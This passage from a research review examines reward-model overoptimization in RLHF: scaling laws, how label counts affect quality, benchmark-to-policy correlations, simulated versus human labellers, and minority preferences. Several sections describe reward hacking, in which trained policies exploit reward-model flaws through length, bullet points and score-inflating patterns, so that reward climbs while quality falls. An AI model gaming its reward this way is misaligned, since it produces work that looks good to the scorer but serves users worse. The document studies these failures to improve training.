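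Gao and colleagues also suggested that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally hard to exploit, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true in general, testing the reward model would be enough to trust a label-efficient method.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

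### What more comparisons buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found the pattern in the number of comparisons that the OpenAI study had missed. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. With M comparisons, this peak was close to

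a + b · √(log M).

On that curve, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 gives half of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000. Going from 20,000 to 200,000, the range of DeepMind's tenfold saving, gives about a third of that total improvement. For the smallest reward model, a formula with plain log M fitted about equally well, but returns diminish steeply under both formulas.

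The theory behind the formula treats the task as picking the best of many random draws. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. The theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation grows with log M. For best-of-N, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidate responses. A developer who simply collects fewer labels should therefore optimise less.

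But the theory assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others', and that nobody considers quality when choosing pairs. It therefore leaves out the benefits of better features and of active learning. Aouad and colleagues also used 300 comparisons per prompt, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 10,000 covered about 34. Their curve measures the value of new prompts as much as that of labels, and it might look different for an ordinary dataset with thousands of prompts.

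Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that training the reward model on more data improved best-of-N results, and that new prompts helped more than extra responses to old ones. The trained policies gained much less than best-of-N did. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four responses per prompt, PPO raised the average score on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model.

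Adding prompts at the policy-training stage requires no human comparisons, but it doesn't always improve the model. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports that adding five million prompts to an original one million brought no improvement. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's response above a reference answer that was supposed to be the best available. The researchers read the highly rated responses and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score.

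Results were better when the experiment kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest reward scores and trained first on mathematics and code, where programs or known answers can check the work. So training was limited by a lack of reliable judgement, which more prompts could not supply. More human comparisons might have supplied it, but the experiment did not vary their number.

A tenfold saving in labels is less valuable than it sounds because labels have diminishing returns. A developer who planned to collect a large number of labels may lose little quality by collecting only a tenth of them, even without a label-saving method.

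### Passing the benchmark and failing in training

A reward model can be accurate on nearly every pair and still be easy to exploit. Suppose one response in 100 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it far too high. Only 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers benchmark accuracy by at most two points. But among 64 responses to one prompt, there is a 47% chance that at least one has the flaw, in which case best-of-64 will select it. With 256 responses, the chance is 92%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that optimisation generally concentrates on the responses whose scores are most overestimated, so average accuracy is a poor guide to the outcome.

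Such flaws are more likely with few labels because more kinds of response go unjudged. The reward model may rank familiar responses well using features it had from the start, while its scores for unusual ones are largely guesses. Benchmarks mostly contain responses from other models, whereas the policy keeps producing new ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open training recipe, describes a Skywork-Reward-V2 model that separated the better and worse responses in the HelpSteer3 dataset more widely than in any other set the developers examined. Yet it struggled to score the policy's own responses to those prompts consistently. The developers used other prompts for the released model and added a penalty for length.

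A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. The minimum training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum tenfold. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model may give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

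Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a reward model's mistakes about responses the policy almost never writes have little effect on training. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even help. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a more common one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. A policy trained on the true rewards first learns to write the 0.8 response almost every time, then takes a long time to switch to the best one. If the reward model scores the 0.8 response at −1, the policy learns the best one directly. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore have very different effects on training, depending on which responses they score wrongly.

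In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Both reward models write out reasons before choosing between responses, and their scores on three benchmarks differ by at most 0.6 points. The policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B, the policy's performance collapsed even as its reward rose.

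On HelpSteer3, the reward model RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, when a user says their presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained with that judge can easily learn to add bullet points. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B further on preference labels alone, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of unsound reasons also rose, to 47%. Rewarding sound reasons as well reduced that share to 29% and raised accuracy to 76.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them, so some reasons counted as unsound may only have differed from Gemini's.

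### How well benchmarks predict the policy

Several groups have trained policies with many reward models and compared the policies' results with the reward models' benchmark scores. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 and 17 with PPO. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the policies. The table gives the correlations. Some are between rankings and others between scores, so small differences between rows mean little.

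| Study and benchmark | Final judge | Best-of-N | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, RewardBench | reward model | 0.75 | 0.61 (PPO) |
| Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | standard tests | 0.87 | levels off (PPO) |
| Frick and colleagues, RewardBench | people | – | negative (DPO) |
| Frick and colleagues, their own benchmark | people | – | 0.77 (DPO) |
| Shang and colleagues, accuracy on training prompts | reward model | – | below 0.4 (RLOO) |

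Benchmarks predict best-of-N performance fairly well, probably because best-of-N only selects among responses the original model would write anyway. They predict the results of policy training less well. In Malik's experiments, reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. A label-saving method that raised a reward model's score from 50 to 68 might therefore not improve the policy. A method that lowered the score by a few points within that range might save labels without making the policy worse.

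Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, even between Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3, which start from the same pretrained network. Malik and colleagues recommend training a new reward model with the recipe of a top one instead of using the released model. For WorldPM and POLAR, following that advice would remove much of the saving, since the compute spent on their pretraining is justified mainly because others can reuse the result. However, POLAR improved policies from several model families, so the problem is not universal.

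Frick and colleagues used nine leading reward models to choose training pairs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant and trained a policy on each set with DPO. They then collected 12,190 human votes on Chatbot Arena. The best policy scored 1,216 and the original assistant 1,178, which implies that the policy would beat the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

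The researchers chose all nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which limited how much that benchmark could explain. They also compared many measures before arriving at the correlation of 0.77. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, even without allowing for the number of measures compared. Their most useful finding may be that a reward model's score on its weakest category predicted the policy's performance better than its average score did, as one would expect if policies exploit weak spots.

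Reward-model size affects the trained policy in a way that benchmark scores may not show. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's answers longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was also about 3% higher with the larger model.

### Simulated and human labellers

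Simulated labels make these experiments affordable, but they are usually less noisy than human labels. The OpenAI gold model's labels were always consistent with one another. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them, and the curve kept its shape. Two simulated judges with this much noise would agree on only 55% to 66% of pairs, a lower rate than for most groups of human annotators. Random noise alone is therefore unlikely to overturn results obtained with a simulator.

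Errors that human labelers share are harder to simulate than random ones, and averaging doesn't remove them. Repeating a test with a second judge can at least show whether the results depend on the first judge's biases. Shang and colleagues repeated their tests with another gold model and with a GPT judge and found similar trends.

When researchers have tested the same idea on both simulated and real people, as with FSPO's personalised responses and the similarity questions about robots, the gain has usually been smaller with real people. Neither result is enough to estimate how much DeepMind's tenfold saving, which was measured with a single simulated judge, would shrink. Repeating DeepMind's comparison with people would take 220,000 labels, or about $286,000 at $1.30 each. Testing 2,000 chosen comparisons against 20,000 ordinary ones would cost about $29,000 and would show whether any large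 saving remains.

### Minority preferences

A single simulated judge also has no minority whose preferences the trained model could neglect. Suppose that 70% of users prefer a brief answer and 30% a detailed one. With unlimited labels, the Bradley–Terry model gives the brief answer a reward that is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. If the starting policy writes both equally often and the penalty for drifting from that policy has strength β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the brief answer exp(0.85/0.1), or about 4,800, times as often as the detailed one. The 30% almost never get the answer they want, even though the reward model represents the split exactly.

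A small sample of annotators may also miss a minority entirely. If a group makes up 5% of users, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly chosen annotators will include none of its members, and a 13% chance with 40. Collecting more comparisons from the same 20 people doesn't help. A developer who wants to save labels without leaving out minorities should cut judgements per person before cutting the number of people.

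Some label-saving steps would remove minority choices even when the sample includes them. In the RLTHF experiment, for example, automatic correction of human labels fixes careless mistakes but also overwrites the labels of anyone with consistent but unusual tastes. Self-training discards pairs on which the reward model has low confidence, including those on which people are evenly divided. Skywork's annotators prioritized uncontroversial pairs.

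The personalised methods described earlier avoid forcing everyone's preferences into one score, but they need some comparisons from each user. Benchmarks are also a poor guide to whether these methods work. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its scores and best-of-N results, and 0.37 with PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other personalised test sets. These correlations come from ranking only about six reward models, so they could all easily be due to chance.

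Another proposal is to replace scores with a general preference model, which predicts the winner of each pair directly. Scores can't represent some patterns of disagreement. If three equal groups of people rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A general preference model can learn this cycle, but *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows in a simple example that the flexibility needs more labels. Suppose people compare every pair among ten responses 20 times, making 900 judgements. A reward model can use 180 of them to estimate each response's score, while a preference model that learns every pair separately has only 20 for each pair. When scores can describe people's preferences, the extra flexibility leaves more room for errors that a policy can exploit.
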